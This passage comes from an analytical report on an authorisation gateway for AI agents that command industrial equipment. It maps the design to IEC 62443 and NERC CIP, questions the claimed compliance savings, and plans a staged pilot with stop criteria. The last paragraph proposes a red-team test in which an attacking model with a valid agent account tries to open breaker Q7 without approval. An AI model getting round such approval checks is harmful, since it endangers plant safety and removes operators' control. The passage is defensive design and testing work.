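Morrison and Whiteside link their design to IEC 62443 and NERC CIP only through broad families of requirements, such as use control. The table maps the design in more detail to IEC 62443-3-3 and the individual NERC CIP standards. This mapping is a reconstruction, and neither standards body has endorsed it.

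| Part of the check | IEC 62443-3-3 | NERC CIP |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | SR 1.2, identification and authentication of software processes and devices | CIP-007, system access control, mainly for interactive users |
| Principal reference | No direct match | No direct match |
| Authorisation grant | SR 2.1, authorisation enforcement | CIP-004, access authorisation for personnel; CIP-005, permitted traffic across the perimeter |
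| Human approval | Dual approval, an enhancement of SR 2.1 | No rule for a single command |
| Audit record | SR 2.8, auditable events; SR 2.12, non-repudiation | CIP-007, security event logging |
| Place at a conduit | SR 5.2, zone boundary protection | CIP-005, electronic security perimeter |

The match with IEC 62443 is closest for agent identity and authorisation, and weaker for human approval. In the standard, dual approval means two people agree to an action with serious consequences, whereas Morrison and Whiteside require one person to approve an agent's request. An assessor might not count the agent as the second party. The standard also requires dual approval only at the highest of its four Security Levels, and advises against it where the response must be immediate, as in an emergency shutdown.

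Similarly, IEC 62443-3-3 requires non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action, only from Security Level 3 for human users and only at Level 4 for software. A plant that aims for Level 2 therefore has no duty under that requirement to prove which agent changed a setpoint, and the signed audit record would improve on what the standard requires.

NERC CIP applies to the North American bulk power system, so it doesn't bind a water works or a factory. Its rules also focus on people and connections. CIP-004 requires a utility to remove a departing employee's remote access within 24 hours, but an agent isn't an employee. CIP-005 has strict rules for interactive remote access, which by definition involves a person and excludes communication between systems, so those rules probably wouldn't cover an agent's writes. The event logging that CIP-007 requires covers logins, failed access attempts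 and malicious code, but not every setpoint or breaker command.

### Would it lower the cost of compliance?

Morrison and Whiteside argue, without giving figures, that plants will adopt the envelope because it meets an existing duty, and that a reusable audit record would cost less than today's custom evidence.

The comparison above weakens the argument. Where a framework doesn't require proof of authority for each command, producing that proof is extra work. A common format doesn't determine what a plant has to build. SC Media's *How to build an OT security operating model* notes that rules such as NERC CIP create accountability for security without defining the specific capabilities a plant should build. An auditor might accept the envelope's records but still want the logs and access reviews the plant already produces.

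The evaluation point would also need its own compliance evidence. A gateway that controls access to protected equipment at a large power station would probably count as an access control system under NERC CIP. The utility would then have to log the gateway's events, track its configuration and, at least once every 35 days, check for security patches.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a plant spends 300 hours a year collecting evidence about access and control, and agents account for 10% of that work. The envelope could then save at most 30 hours a year. If staff spend two hours a week maintaining keys, grants and the table of registers, the check takes 104 hours a year, at least 74 more than it saves. It would break even only if agents accounted for at least 35% or so of the evidence work.

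The claim may hold for a company with many agents from different vendors, which could otherwise need a separate evidence process for each. It may also hold after an incident, when a signed record could save investigators weeks. Most plants today have few or no agents that send commands, so they would need to justify the check by the harm it prevents. A plant that expects savings should measure its present costs before installing the check.

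### A staged pilot

Morrison and Whiteside suggest starting with one class of equipment or one high-consequence operation. For enforcement, a low-consequence setpoint is a better place to start, because a wrong refusal there costs little. In the factory example, a pilot could begin with the boiler setpoint TC-3 and reach breaker Q7 last:

1. **List the routes.** Staff identify every device, account and program that can write to TC-3 or Q7, change default passwords and remove write access that nobody needs.
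2. **Test on a bench.** Engineers connect the evaluation point to a spare PLC and a simulator. They send it altered values, swapped devices and repeated approvals, then cut the power, delay replies and let the revocation list expire.
3. **Observe the live plant.** The agent submits complete requests, but the gateway doesn't forward them. Operators enter the changes they agree with, and engineers compare the gateway's decisions with the operators'.
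4. **Enforce on one setpoint.** The agent may change TC-3 within a narrow range while an operator is on duty. Staff practise taking over after a refusal.
5. **Add one breaker.** The agent may request the opening of Q7 with a person's approval. The plant also rehearses isolation until the stored data passes its age limit.

The first stage may take longer than it sounds, because an organisation can't know which devices bypass the check until it knows which devices it has. In a report of 30 September 2026, the US Government Accountability Office found that only seven of 22 civilian agencies had fully met a requirement to list their networked industrial and Internet of Things devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*. The lists had been due two years earlier.

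MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure* reports similar advice from speakers at an industry event in December. Walid Dimachkie of Appgate recommended finding existing remote access routes, including ones unknown to the security team. Justin Chin of Ping Identity suggested running gateways in monitoring-only mode before tightening the rules. Both work for companies that sell access products, but their advice is sensible for traffic that a plant already depends on. It is less suitable for a new agent, because a gateway that only monitors would let the agent's mistakes reach the boiler. The third stage therefore keeps the operator between the agent and the equipment.

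The plant should agree in advance on what to measure and which results would stop the pilot:

| Measure | How to obtain it | Result that should stop the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong acceptances | Send commands with deliberate faults on the bench | Any acceptance |
| Wrong refusals | Have an engineer review each refusal | More than operators can handle alongside their other work |
| Unexplained changes | Compare equipment logs with the gateway's log and operators' entries | Any change that staff can't trace |
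| Delay | Record the slowest 1% of checks as well as the average | A delay beyond the limit set for that command |
| Revocation time | Revoke a test agent's grant and time the first refusal | Longer than the plant's declared limit |
| Unresolved outcomes | Count accepted commands whose effect nobody can confirm | Any report of such a command as performed or refused |
| Quality of approval | Run drills with mismatched requests | Approvers regularly sign them |
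| Staff time | Record hours before and during the pilot | None, but the result tests the cost claim |

Small trials can easily miss rare faults. If the evaluation point refuses all of 300 randomly chosen faulty commands, that shows with 95% confidence only that it would wrongly accept fewer than about 1% of such commands. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests, which is practical with a script on a test bench but not on a live boiler. An agent that changes TC-3 twenty times a day would send 600 commands in a month. At the 0.3% rate of wrong refusals that Microsoft's system had, about two of those commands would be wrongly refused, too few to estimate the rate well.

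Random faults also differ from a determined attacker. Before the fifth stage, the plant could commission a test like Booz Allen's on a copy of the pilot system and give the attacking model a valid agent account. The system should fail the test if the model opens the copy of Q7 by any route without a matching approval, even if the evaluation point worked correctly.
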